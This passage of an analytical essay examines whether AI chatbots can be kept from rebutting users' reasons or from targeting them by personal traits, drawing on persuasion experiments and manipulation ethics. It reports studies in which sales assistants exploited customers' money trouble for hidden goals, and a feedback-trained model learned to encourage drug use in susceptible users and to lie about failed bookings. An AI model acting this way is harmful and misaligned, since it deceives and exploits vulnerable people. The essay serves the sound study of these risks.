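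Even a change of subject gets its meaning from what came before it. In one of Grice's examples, a guest at a genteel tea party calls Mrs. X an old bag. After an appalled silence, another guest remarks on the delightful weather. The others assume that the remark is relevant somehow, and work out that the second guest is refusing to discuss Mrs. X.

Premise 1 is therefore hard to deny, but it requires only that the reply M vary with what the person said, including their stated reason R. The remark about the weather meets that requirement without disputing anything. Whether a model has to counter poor reasons depends on premise 2.

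### Four replies that do not counter

Suppose again that someone says jet fuel cannot melt steel, so fire did not bring the towers down. A chatbot could ask where they first came across the argument. It could summarize: "So for you, the whole question depends on how hot the fires were." It could decline to discuss the attacks, or it could set out both sides. All four replies are coherent, and a person might give any of them.

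Setting out both sides is a milder form of counterargument. To set out both sides of this dispute, a reply has to include the fact that steel weakens long before it melts, which is the same point that undercuts the person's reason.

The other three replies are relevant and contain nothing false, but they may say too little, depending on what the person wants. Somebody who is describing how they came to distrust the government may only want a listener. But if they ask, "If the fire couldn't melt the steel, what did bring the towers down?", any true and adequate answer will mention that hot steel loses strength. That answer undercuts their argument even if it isn't meant as a rebuttal. Premise 2 therefore holds when people ask for an explanation or an assessment, but not for every coherent reply to a poor reason.

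### Questions can change minds too

A chatbot that only asked questions might still persuade people. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) tested one in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*. Street epistemologists ask people how they arrived at a belief and how reliable their method was, without arguing against the belief.

The researchers surveyed 2,036 Americans. Three quarters were assigned to the part about conspiracy theories, where they rated seven theories from 0 to 10. For each person, the researchers picked a theory that the person had rated at least 6, choosing the one rated closest to 8 so that most people would have some doubts. They randomly assigned people to one of three tasks. One group talked with a chatbot that asked for their reasons for believing the theory and then for their reservations, but introduced no facts of its own. Another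 group wrote down their reservations in a text box, and the third wrote down their reasons for believing the theory.

Belief fell significantly in all three groups, and no two groups differed significantly, so the chatbot did no better than an empty text box. Belief fell about as much when people wrote about their reservations about food claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Meyer and colleagues conclude that reflection weakens beliefs of any kind, and they warn that somebody could use it to weaken true ones. Reflection did not significantly change the beliefs of the third of participants most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere.

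The experiment had no group that simply answered twice, so some of the fall may be the slight decline that usually occurs when people who gave high ratings are asked again. If that decline explained much of the fall, the groups would be expected to have similar results, as they did. The study is weak evidence that questions persuade, and it provides no evidence that a chatbot has to ask them.

Better evidence comes from deep canvassing, in which a canvasser asks a voter about their views without judging them, and the two exchange personal stories. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested it in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), a study in South Florida in which 56 canvassers went to the doors of 501 voters. The conversations lasted about ten minutes and encouraged voters to take the perspective of someone facing prejudice. They reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least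 three months.

Their follow-up, *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (2020), reports three experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven American locations. In one experiment, conversations about unauthorized immigrants had no effect when they included only arguments, but shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months when they also included an exchange of stories. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that would be a shift of two points.

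Canvassers who listen and tell stories are still persuading people, which is why campaigns send them. But in deep canvassing, much of the material comes from the voter's own experience, and in the chatbot study, the reservations came from the participant. Under the definitions used here, such replies are not responsive counterarguments, because the questioner offers no evidence. The exchange is still a persuasive dialogue if it tends to change belief. A questioner can also put an argument into a question, as in "Does steel have to melt before it bends?", which is the undercut phrased as a question.

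Language models seem worse at this than at arguing. One of the eight prompts in the large political experiments of 2025 was an instruction to use deep canvassing. Temple Law's *Bots Facts and Persuasion* (2025) quotes the finding that this prompt did significantly worse than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. A developer could probably make a chatbot less persuasive, though not entirely unpersuasive, by having it ask questions instead of offering evidence.

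Agreeing with people can also influence them. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes an experiment at the University of Michigan in which 482 adults chose what to do in a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. When a chatbot agreed with their reasoning, they became more confident in their choice. A chatbot that goes along with poor reasons instead of countering them may therefore strengthen the beliefs those reasons support.

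### Facts without persuasive intent

According to Premise 3, a truthful counterargument shifts belief even if nobody wants it to. The best evidence comes from *Just the Facts*, in which one group's belief fell although the model was instructed to inform, not to persuade. The model may still have been more forceful than a neutral reference book, since an instruction does not remove every habit acquired in training, but whoever ran it had asked only for information.

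Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports a study with a similar finding outside debates. People's social and political opinions shifted after they read the summaries that popular chatbots give in response to simple queries about historical events. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) adds that this could happen even when the information was accurate. A summary can influence people through what it includes and leaves out. But these readers had not given any reasons for the chatbot to answer, so the study supports only the part of the premise about intention.

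Premise 3 is too strong if it means that counterarguments always work. In the Michigan experiment, people whose reasoning the chatbot challenged did not become significantly less confident. They rated the AI as more machine-like and were less interested in using it again for such conversations. But the dilemmas had no objectively right answer, so the chatbot could not cite a fact like the strength of hot steel. The premise is most plausible where the person's reason depends on a factual claim that the model can correct.

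*Just the Facts*, by Costello and colleagues, tested persuasion without counterarguments by having one group talk to a model that had to persuade without evidence or reasoning. The abstract of an earlier version, with 1,297 participants, reports a null effect for this group. The later version says only that the reduction in belief was substantially smaller. Other experiments suggest that some of the effect usually remains. When researchers barred chatbots from using facts and evidence in conversations about elections in Canada and Poland, the chatbots' persuasive power fell by more than half, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. In Hopkins and colleagues' study of conversations about election fraud, plain disagreement lowered the general belief about as much as argument did.

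The conclusion that removing responsive counterargument damages conversation now looks ambiguous. It is false if damage means that the replies stop making sense, because the model without evidence could still converse. A developer can remove most of the effect on belief and keep the conversation fluent, but the model then leaves out relevant facts. For example, it cannot explain how heat weakens steel to a person whose whole case depends on that point, even if it has that information.

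The person may also draw the wrong conclusion from the silence. According to Grice, listeners assume a cooperative speaker says as much as the conversation needs. Someone who gives a well-informed chatbot an argument and gets only a sympathetic summary back could reasonably infer that the chatbot found nothing wrong with it. The chatbot can avoid this by saying openly that it will not assess the argument, although this is less helpful.

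### Ability, disposition and amount

The three meanings of suppression set out earlier apply very differently here. An operator can keep someone's age out of the prompt but not their reasons, because the reasons are in the messages the model has to reply to.

The inseparability argument is convincing when applied to a model's ability to answer reasons. Removing that ability would be drastic, because a model uses the same general skill to detect that a conclusion does not follow from its premise as it does to find a gap in a proof, a bug in a program or a weak paragraph in a student's essay. Removing that skill for political beliefs while keeping it for everything else would probably be very hard.

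Changing the disposition is much easier, since only the prompt was different for the group without evidence. Some dispositions also go beyond what a relevant reply requires. MIT Sloan describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group employees questioned a language model's suggestions for a business case. The harder they challenged it, the harder it defended its original answer. A relevant reply has to address an objection, but it can do so by conceding the point or admitting uncertainty. A developer could therefore train a model not to respond this defensively without removing anything it needs for conversation.

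Developers can also change how much a model argues without changing whether it argues. In the inseparability argument, responsive counterargument is either present or absent. But a chatbot could answer the point about steel in two sentences, or then add 20 more facts about the investigation, and both replies would be responsive.

### An AI held to human speed

The best evidence on amount comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four preregistered experiments compared AI models with human persuaders, using 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary participants, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers.

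In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, then chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders followed a prompt that emphasized information, so they probably made more claims than a chatbot would by default.

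Across the first two experiments, AI moved people an average of 13.9 points more than the control conversation did. Elite debaters moved people less than the AI did, even though they could win £1,000 bonuses and had held practice conversations beforehand. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. In the same experiment, they slowed an AI to the debaters' pace and shortened its messages to about the length of the debaters' messages.

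| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points below the unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | Under 1 | 0 |

The coached debaters tied with the constrained AI. Coaching did not bring them level with the AI at its normal speed.

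Controlling the length took some ingenuity, because models that were told to keep to a word count complied only loosely. The researchers reset the target every day:

next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

where E is the average length they wanted, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the conversations already collected. Suppose they wanted 51 words and the model had averaged 57 by the halfway point. The next target would be (51 − 28.5) / 0.5 = 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51.

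The constraint cut the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation by about two thirds, from about 37 to about 12, but it cut the AI's effect by only about 30%, or 4.2 points. If the drop in claims caused the whole difference, each halving of the number of claims reduced the effect by about 2.6 points. This also helps explain why shorter replies seemed to make little difference in *Just the Facts*, whose groups were too small to reliably detect a reduction of this size.

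With its replies limited in length, the model could still read every message and answer every reason, and it remained about as persuasive as a coached champion debater. But the researchers did not measure how often its replies addressed what the person had said. The limit also had drawbacks. People rated the model's arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale, reported learning about 12 points less and felt 6.8 points less understood. Some of the claims the model dropped may have been true and relevant, and some may have been answers that a particular person needed. A better limit might keep only the sentences that answer the person's stated reason, but nobody in these experiments tried this.

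The experiment also changed speed and length together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The researchers suggest that long, instant messages may leave people less opportunity to evaluate and argue against what they read. However, the number of claims predicted persuasion for both humans and AI, and once the researchers accounted for it, they no longer detected a difference in persuasion between the two.

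The total number of claims predicted a persuader's effect better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims barely correlated with whether people felt that their partner had made things up (0.05). The inseparability argument applies only to truthful replies, so it is no reason to tolerate false ones, and a developer who removed them would improve the conversation.

In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts, and the AI still outperformed them by 6 points.

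The AI also outperformed professional canvassers. In the third experiment, 19 canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers moved people 6.9 points more than the control did, and the AI moved people 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. In the fourth, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

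Five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect among people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new donation.

Another way to limit the force of an AI's arguments is to warn the reader and leave the AI's replies unchanged. In the two experiments of *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may then present information selectively. This warning helped protect them against political persuasion by AI. In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, the AI still reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory when they knew in advance that it would try to change their minds. The studies differ in topic and in the wording of their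 warnings, so a warning may protect political attitudes better than belief in a conspiracy theory that the facts contradict.

### When replies miss the reasons

Lisker, Gottschalk and Mihaljević (2025), in *Debunking with Dialogue*, found that a fluent model does not automatically answer people's reasons, although the inseparability argument can give that impression. They collected 152 posts on X that promoted conspiracy theories and asked GPT-4o and two much smaller models to write replies. The prompt described four approaches: checking facts, offering other explanations, telling a counter-story and encouraging critical thinking.

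The replies were often generic, repetitive or superficial. An opening such as "It's natural to feel concerned" is coherent but would fit almost any post. About 10% of the replies contained invented material. The models also responded to fear too often. GPT-4o responded to it as a main motive in 52% of cases, whereas human readers found it in fewer than 5% of the posts.

These models date from 2024, and the task made responsive replies difficult. The replies had to be short and avoid repeating false claims, which made it hard to answer the jet-fuel argument, for example, without mentioning jet fuel. They were also meant more for bystanders reading the thread than for the person who wrote the post. The study shows that responsiveness depends on the instructions and the setting as well as the model's fluency.

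People notice when an answer lacks substance. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues asked 474 participants whose belief had not fallen why the AI had failed to persuade them. Some said its answers lacked depth or gave too little evidence, and some doubted that the AI was trustworthy or objective.

A model may also have few reasons to answer because the person gives few. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's view, but some participants thought they were talking with another human. Those who thought they were talking with an AI disagreed less, used "but" and "however" less often, and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They were also more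 persuaded.

Tomaino's explanation is that people think an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in arguing with it and don't rehearse the reasons for their own view. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers described the AI as open to persuasion or gave participants the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when participants received a single message that they could not answer.

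If people argue less with an AI, their commitment stores contain fewer stated reasons, and the model has to ask for reasons, guess at them or make a general case. If it persuades people because they stay quiet, the persuasion is not a by-product of answering their reasons. This may matter less in the conspiracy experiments, where participants wrote down their reasons before the conversation. That could be why *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that belief fell whether people thought they were talking with an AI or a human expert, although the different subjects could also explain it.

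The inseparability argument therefore holds only in a narrower form. A model that can understand a conversation can probably recognize a poor reason in it, and a truthful answer to someone who asks about that reason will often weaken their belief. A developer can forbid that answer without ending the conversation, but the people who asked will not learn what is wrong with their argument. To answer truthfully, the model does not need to make 37 claims when one would be enough, or to keep arguing after the person has understood the point and still disagrees.

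## Whether targeting by traits can be removed on its own

A developer who keeps a chatbot's answers to people's reasons could still try to remove trait-based targeting. The case for thinking this possible has four premises:

1. To target someone's traits, a system needs an input beyond the stated reasons: either a profile that somebody supplies or an estimate that the system forms itself.
2. A developer can withhold that input, or train the system not to use it.
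3. The system's replies to stated reasons stay as good as they were.
4. The trait does not come back through the reasons themselves.

Premise 1 is true almost by definition. If the reasons stay fixed and the reply still changes with the trait, the system must have some information about the trait. But a system can easily estimate the trait on its own, which makes the other premises harder to defend.

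### What models infer without being told

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave GPT-4 a Reddit comment complaining about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 correctly placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that kind of turn. The researchers then gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for eight traits, including age, income and relationship status. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the correct answer about 95% of the time. The researchers had labeled the profiles by reading them, so these figures cover traits that a careful human could also find. The models could still infer traits after anonymization software had processed the comments, because they picked up on slang and context that the software had left in.

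Those models were instructed to guess, but *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that a chatbot can hold such estimates without being asked for them. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read a user's age, gender, education and social class from a Llama 2 chatbot's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They had 19 people ask the chatbot about clothes, travel and exercise. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average.

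A probe can find information the model never uses, so Chen and colleagues also changed the model's estimates of the user to see whether its answers changed. When they asked about getting to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set its estimate of the user's social class to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. A participant who made the same change while planning ten days in the Maldives got an eight-day itinerary.

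Both studies used models that are now old, but later work has found similar behavior in newer ones. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) reports that models infer users' demographics from stereotyped cues, and that for some groups the inference persists even after the user states a different identity. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that models changed their medical, legal and salary advice depending on social markers in a person's wording, including on factual questions where identity should make no difference.

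*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) tested five models on pairs of conversations that covered the same topics but differed in small cues, such as slang, food or a holiday. Each conversation ended with a request for five movies. Cues that suggested a Black user or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues that suggested a white user changed no model's recommendations. The study measured movie recommendations rather than changes in belief, and the models were fairly small. Still, a model usually has the input that premise 1 describes, even when no one supplies a profile.

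### Four places to intervene

The simplest measure is to keep profiles and records of earlier chats out of the prompt, but the person's own messages still reveal traits. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) describes a method that neutralizes irrelevant identity details in a question before the model answers, but it covers only identity that the user states outright, not identity that shows in their style. In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) had ten models try to persuade simulated clients, each played by a language model with a written profile. Showing the persuaders the true profile raised their persuasion scores by an average of 18.24%. For two of the persuaders, the researchers withheld the profile and had a small model infer one from the dialogue. Scores still rose by 9.1%, about half as much as the true profile raised them for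 those two. Simulated clients may follow their profiles more predictably than people would, so these percentages are a poor guide to real persuasion, but they suggest that a system can make up for some of what an operator withholds.

A developer can instead instruct the model to ignore the person's background. This takes almost no effort and applies to inferred traits as well as supplied ones. But Yan and colleagues found that an instruction to ignore demographics occasionally made the recommendations more stereotyped. The developer also can't verify that the model obeyed by asking it, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, language models are very unreliable at explaining how they arrived at an answer.

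Training could make the rule part of the model. The developer would write two versions of each conversation, with the same reasons but different traits, and penalize the model when its replies to them differ. If t and t′ are the two traits, training would minimize

usual training loss + λ × distance between P(M | R, t) and P(M | R, t′)

where λ sets how much sameness counts against the model's other goals. This reaches inferred traits, provided that the pairs contain the cues from which the model infers them. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, built a large set of such pairs for a study of sales assistants. They used it to test the assistants and to train detectors of bad replies, not to train better assistants. The detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability that were missing from their training data, and a model trained on pairs might have the same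 weakness.

A developer with access to the model's activations can alter its estimate of the person while it writes. Yan and colleagues compared activations with and without a cue and averaged the differences, which gave them a direction associated with that cue. They then removed that direction from the activations. If a is an activation and d is the direction, scaled to length 1, then

a′ = a − (a · d) d

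In the three models they tried, this suppressed the cue's influence at least as well as an instruction did, and scores on general benchmarks mostly held up. But when a conversation contained cues to two traits, removing the influence of one without affecting the other worked only for some models and traits. Neplenbroek and colleagues used a related method to steer a model's estimate toward the user's stated identity. The developer has to know which trait to look for, and the person's words remain in the conversation, so the model may still infer the trait another way. Even so, altering the estimate comes closer than the other measures to making a model unable to target a trait.

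### When the reasons give the trait away

Premise 4 concerns what a person's reasons reveal about their traits, which no filter on profiles can remove. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and 20% of A but only 5% of B give a certain reason for a belief. Then 200 people from A and 50 from B give that reason, so someone who gives it has an 80% chance of belonging to A, up from 50% before they spoke.

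Suppose a second reason is just as lopsided, and that within each group, people who give the first reason are no more likely than others to give the second. Then 40 people from A and between two and three from B give both reasons, and the chance that such a person belongs to A is 94%. The general rule is

odds of A after the reason = odds of A before × P(reason | A) / P(reason | B)

Here the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 4 to 1, then to 16 to 1. In practice, people often give certain reasons together, and then the second reason raises the odds by less. If everyone who gave the first reason also gave the second, hearing the second would not change the odds.

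So premise 4 is false if it means that the reasons carry no information about the trait, and the operator cannot delete that information without deleting the reasons. The premise is more plausible as a claim about what the system does with the information. An examiner may recognize a student's handwriting and still give the essay the mark it deserves. Similarly, a model could estimate a 94% chance that someone belongs to group A and still pass the counterfactual test, by giving them the same answer it would give someone outside the group who offered the same reasons.

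The test leaves a loophole, because a system could use the reason as a stand-in for the trait. Suppose a soothing reply works well on group A, and the system sends it to everybody who gives the reason, since most of them belong to A. Among people who give that reason, the trait doesn't change the reply, so the test finds nothing. A tester could notice that the soothing reply doesn't dispute the reason. It would be harder to notice a system choosing whichever of several sound counterarguments works best on group A. The tester could try a similar reason that both groups give equally often and see whether the system still prefers that counterargument. This targeting is cruder than targeting with a profile, because members of group B who give the same reason get the reply meant for group A.

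### Running the counterfactual test on a model

To run the test, a tester collects a few hundred conversations in which people give reasons for a belief, and writes two versions of each that differ only in the trait. The model writes many replies to every version. The tester trains a classifier on some of the replies to guess which version the model was answering, then tries it on replies to conversations left out of the training. If both versions are equally common, guessing at random is right half the time.

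A score reliably above 50% shows that the trait changed the replies, and it also puts a lower limit on how much they changed. If D is the distance between the two sets of replies, on the scale from 0 to 1 used earlier for the invented example, then

best possible accuracy = (1 + D) / 2

In that example D was 0.7, so the best possible classifier would be right 85% of the time. If a tester's classifier is right 60% of the time, D must be at least 0.2. With 1,000 unrelated test replies, a classifier that only guessed would rarely score above 53%. But replies to the same conversation resemble each other, so a tester needs many different conversations, not just many replies.

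A score near 50% is weaker evidence, because the classifier may be poor or the tester may have chosen cues that this model ignores. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) reports that highly explicit cues, which may be unnatural, bias a model's answers more than implicit ones do. A tester should therefore present each trait in several ways, such as a line in a profile, a remark by the person, and the person's writing style.

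The classifier will also detect harmless differences, such as a kind word to an anxious person, so the tester still has to compare the model with and without a persuasive goal. Jiang and colleagues made this comparison for the assistants on company websites, whose instructions can include a sales goal that the customer never sees.

The experiment used 540 everyday decisions, each with two options. Each model first recommended an option without being given a goal, and the other option then became the company's goal. The customer's message included either a sentence that showed vulnerability, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now", or a matching one that said the opposite. In one case, a customer asked an airline's assistant whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When instructed to promote the voucher,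 it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

The researchers measured how often replies used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to accept the company's option. If E is that share, then

targeting = (E with goal − E without goal, vulnerable sentence) − (E with goal − E without goal, opposite sentence)

The subtraction removes the effect the goal has on customers in general, vulnerable or not. Across nine open models whose instructions openly stated a goal, the remaining effect was 6.7 percentage points for distress and 10.4 for money trouble. Having nobody to talk to made no difference. The effect reversed for lack of knowledge, at −3.4 points, meaning the goal led the assistants to exploit a customer's claim to know the subject more than an admission of ignorance.

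Of the 15 models tested, all but GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's goal, and 12 used distress or money trouble to do it. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of its replies under any of the instructions, which shows that a company can release a model that mostly refuses to sell against its own advice. Because it hardly argued for the goal, its results don't show whether a model can argue hard for a goal without targeting the person's traits. The customers were scripted, so the experiment cannot show whether the pressure would have worked on anybody.

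### Training that rewards targeting

In that study, an operator wrote the model's goal, but training can also produce targeting that nobody asked for. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama 3 model to earn good ratings from simulated users, whose ratings came from another language model. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling or drug use. Most rewarded good advice, but some susceptible users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the habit. The chatbot could see notes on each user's character, and the notes on the susceptible users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

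Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and to behave properly with everyone else. Before replying to a man three days off methamphetamine, a model trained this way wrote in its reasoning that it would tell him he needed a small hit to get through the week.

The researchers then removed the obvious clues, in experiments where half of the users were susceptible. Without the notes, and with only subtle hints in what users wrote, the model struggled to identify susceptible users from a single message but had no trouble after two turns. When all users opened with identical messages, the model had to find out who was susceptible by talking to them, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. In another version, the only difference was that susceptible users liked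 red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described gullibility.

This is a serious problem for any rule that lists forbidden traits. Nobody would think to list favorite color, but under this kind of training, any cue that predicts a reward becomes useful to the model. Park and colleagues found something similar when they predicted which comments would change a Reddit user's mind. The facts that helped varied with the topic and the model making the prediction, rather than being a fixed set of demographics.

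Hiding the clearest cues may only delay the targeting. Suppose that a harmful reply gains as much reward from a susceptible user as it loses from anyone else. Its expected reward is then positive once the model's estimate of the chance that the user is susceptible exceeds 50%. If 2% of users are susceptible, the odds start at 1 to 49. Two independent clues, each four times as common among susceptible users, raise the chance to only about 25%. A third such clue, which a long conversation can easily contain, raises it to 57%, enough to make the expected reward positive.

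Suppression may not survive this pressure. The model that Williams and colleagues started from already had safety training, and it learned the harmful behavior within a few rounds. Adding standard safety examples did little, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations often helped but had side effects. For example, a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings stopped lying but began talking users out of booking. Standard tests for toxicity and flattering agreement mostly failed to detect the changes. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores on these tests were no different from the original's.

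None of these measures penalized the model specifically for treating people differently, so training on matched pairs might do better. But the penalty would have to outweigh the reward from targeting for every cue the model could find. It may be safer to remove the reward by scoring each reply on its average success with everyone who gave the same reasons. The model would then gain nothing by fitting its reply to one person's weaknesses. Conventional feedback from paid annotators has some of this advantage, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply.

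No one seems to have published a direct replication with real users. Williams and colleagues point to a user study from the same period in which training on annotators' feedback had similar effects in lower-stakes tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to write messages that would earn a "Love" reaction. In the most aggressive version, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because messages such as "bye, sending love!" had earned that reaction before. This is evidence that models exploit users' feedback, but not that they pick out the users who are easiest to exploit. The 2024 result is therefore best read as a demonstration that training can produce such targeting in simulation, not as a measure of how often deployed systems do it.

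### What the replies would lose

Premise 3 holds for many traits. Where someone's identity has no bearing on the question, ignoring it may even improve the answer. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* reports that irrelevant identity details made models' answers less factual, less complete and less safe. In the study by Chen and colleagues, one participant reported that answers became much shorter after the chatbot's estimate of their education or class was changed. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male.

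Other traits are necessary for a good answer. A clear explanation has to suit the reader's age and expertise, and the safe dose of a medicine can depend on age. Someone who writes that fear has kept them awake may need help with that before the figures for steel. The benchmarks in the study by Yan and colleagues tested general abilities, so good scores do not show that a model can still adapt an explanation to its reader. Some people also want tailoring. One man in the study by Chen and colleagues kept getting suggestions for dresses and would have preferred stereotyped advice for men.

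The airline customer's lack of money is a trait, but it is also a good reason to prefer $420 to $150. A model that ignored it would give worse advice. The assistant went wrong by using it to argue for the smaller amount. Removing every response to traits would therefore make premise 3 false, so a developer would want a narrower rule that forbids the model from using traits to persuade but still lets it use them to be clear, safe or relevant.

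Jiang and colleagues' labels follow a similar rule. Exploitation did not include sympathizing with customers, explaining costs to them or using their situation to argue against the company's option. Their two human annotators agreed closely on whether a reply pushed the company's option (0.90, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but less well on whether it exploited the customer's situation (0.69). Trained detectors recognized exploitation from the reply alone with 79% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. General-purpose models used as judges averaged 62% at best.

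Regulators who enforced a ban message by message at that accuracy would make many mistakes. If 50 of every 1,000 replies were exploitative and a detector classified 79% of each kind correctly, it would flag about 40 exploitative replies and about 200 innocent ones. Proving that the company was responsible would be harder still. When the company instructed the assistant to hide its goal, detectors could barely tell whether a push came from such a goal, scoring 53 on a scale where 50 is guessing. Training them on several styles of instruction raised the score to 84.

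A ban that applies to systems is more workable. A developer, or an auditor with access to the model, can run thousands of matched conversations with and without a persuasive goal and measure the average difference, which doesn't require judging every reply correctly. The rule could limit that difference for named traits and several kinds of cue. Such a test would have detected the use of money trouble by most of the models that Jiang and colleagues tested, though probably not a preference for people who like red. The test is harder to run when the persuasive goal comes from training on users' approval, because there is no instruction to remove and the tester has to compare the model before and after that training.

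The narrower rule also leaves the model able to target people by their traits. A chatbot that is allowed to notice a user's distress in order to help still has the estimate it would need to exploit that distress, and only its disposition keeps it from doing so. An operator's new instructions or further training could change that disposition, so a result from one version of a system can't be assumed to hold for the next.

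## Whether the line separates persuasion from manipulation

The usual reason for suppressing only trait-based targeting is moral. A system that answers your reasons treats you as someone who can weigh an argument, while a system that plays on your fear tries to change your mind without giving you anything to weigh. If that is right, a developer who removes this targeting removes manipulation and keeps persuasion. Simon draws a similar distinction, in which persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation skips that process by deceiving them.

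### What counts as manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Persuasion appeals openly to someone's judgment, and coercion leaves them only one acceptable option. In both cases they know what is happening, whereas a manipulated person does not. According to the paper, manipulative practices are hidden, exploit a weakness in how a person or group makes decisions, and are targeted at that person or group. One of its examples is a leaked Facebook document from 2017, which reportedly described how the company could detect when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target advertisements.

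The soothing reply in the jet-fuel example fits this description, because the person doesn't know that the system has guessed at their fear and is targeting it. But Susser and colleagues consider only hiddenness necessary for manipulation. They call targeting "an exacerbating condition" that makes a hidden influence more effective and more worrying.

Their own examples show how different this line is from the one between reasons and traits. Suppose you love martinis but worry about your weight, and your friends secretly arrange for you to see articles about the calories in alcohol. On this account, your friends have manipulated you, even though the articles address a worry you really have. If they instead parade martinis in front of you when you shouldn't drink, they haven't manipulated you, because you can see what they are doing. By the same logic, a sales assistant with a secret goal could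 manipulate a customer with accurate facts, and a chatbot that announced it was trying to calm a frightened person might not be manipulating them.

Other philosophers define manipulation differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three groups.

Some define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. A strict reading of this definition covers subliminal messages but misses guilt trips, because someone who feels guilty can still deliberate. If the definition is widened to any influence that isn't rational, it covers too much, including dressing up for a job interview.

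Others treat manipulation as trickery that leads someone into a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation or a preoccupation with something irrelevant. This explains why Iago's treatment of Othello counts as manipulation, but not why nagging and peer pressure seem manipulative even when they fool nobody. A third group describes manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. This account covers nagging and emotional blackmail, though most of these philosophers claim only that some manipulation works this way.

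None of these accounts depends on whether a message drew on someone's reasons or their traits. The philosopher Claudia Mills explains how even an argument can be manipulative. She writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason that works is as useful to the manipulator as a good one. The system that argued about student fees came close to using reasons this way when it chose counterarguments by predicting which would move a particular person, although its arguments may all have been sound.

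El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, apply the distinction to language models in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). They define rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation as influence that exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making.

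El-Sayed and colleagues also separate the harm done by the process of persuasion from the harm done by its outcome. Manipulation harms a person's autonomy even if the result is good. Rational persuasion does not, but it can still end badly, as when someone takes good advice about diet and develops an eating disorder. They add that arguing in jargon the listener cannot understand is manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. On their view, the four pages of heat-transfer equations described earlier are manipulative, even though they answer a stated reason.

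### When a responsive reply misleads

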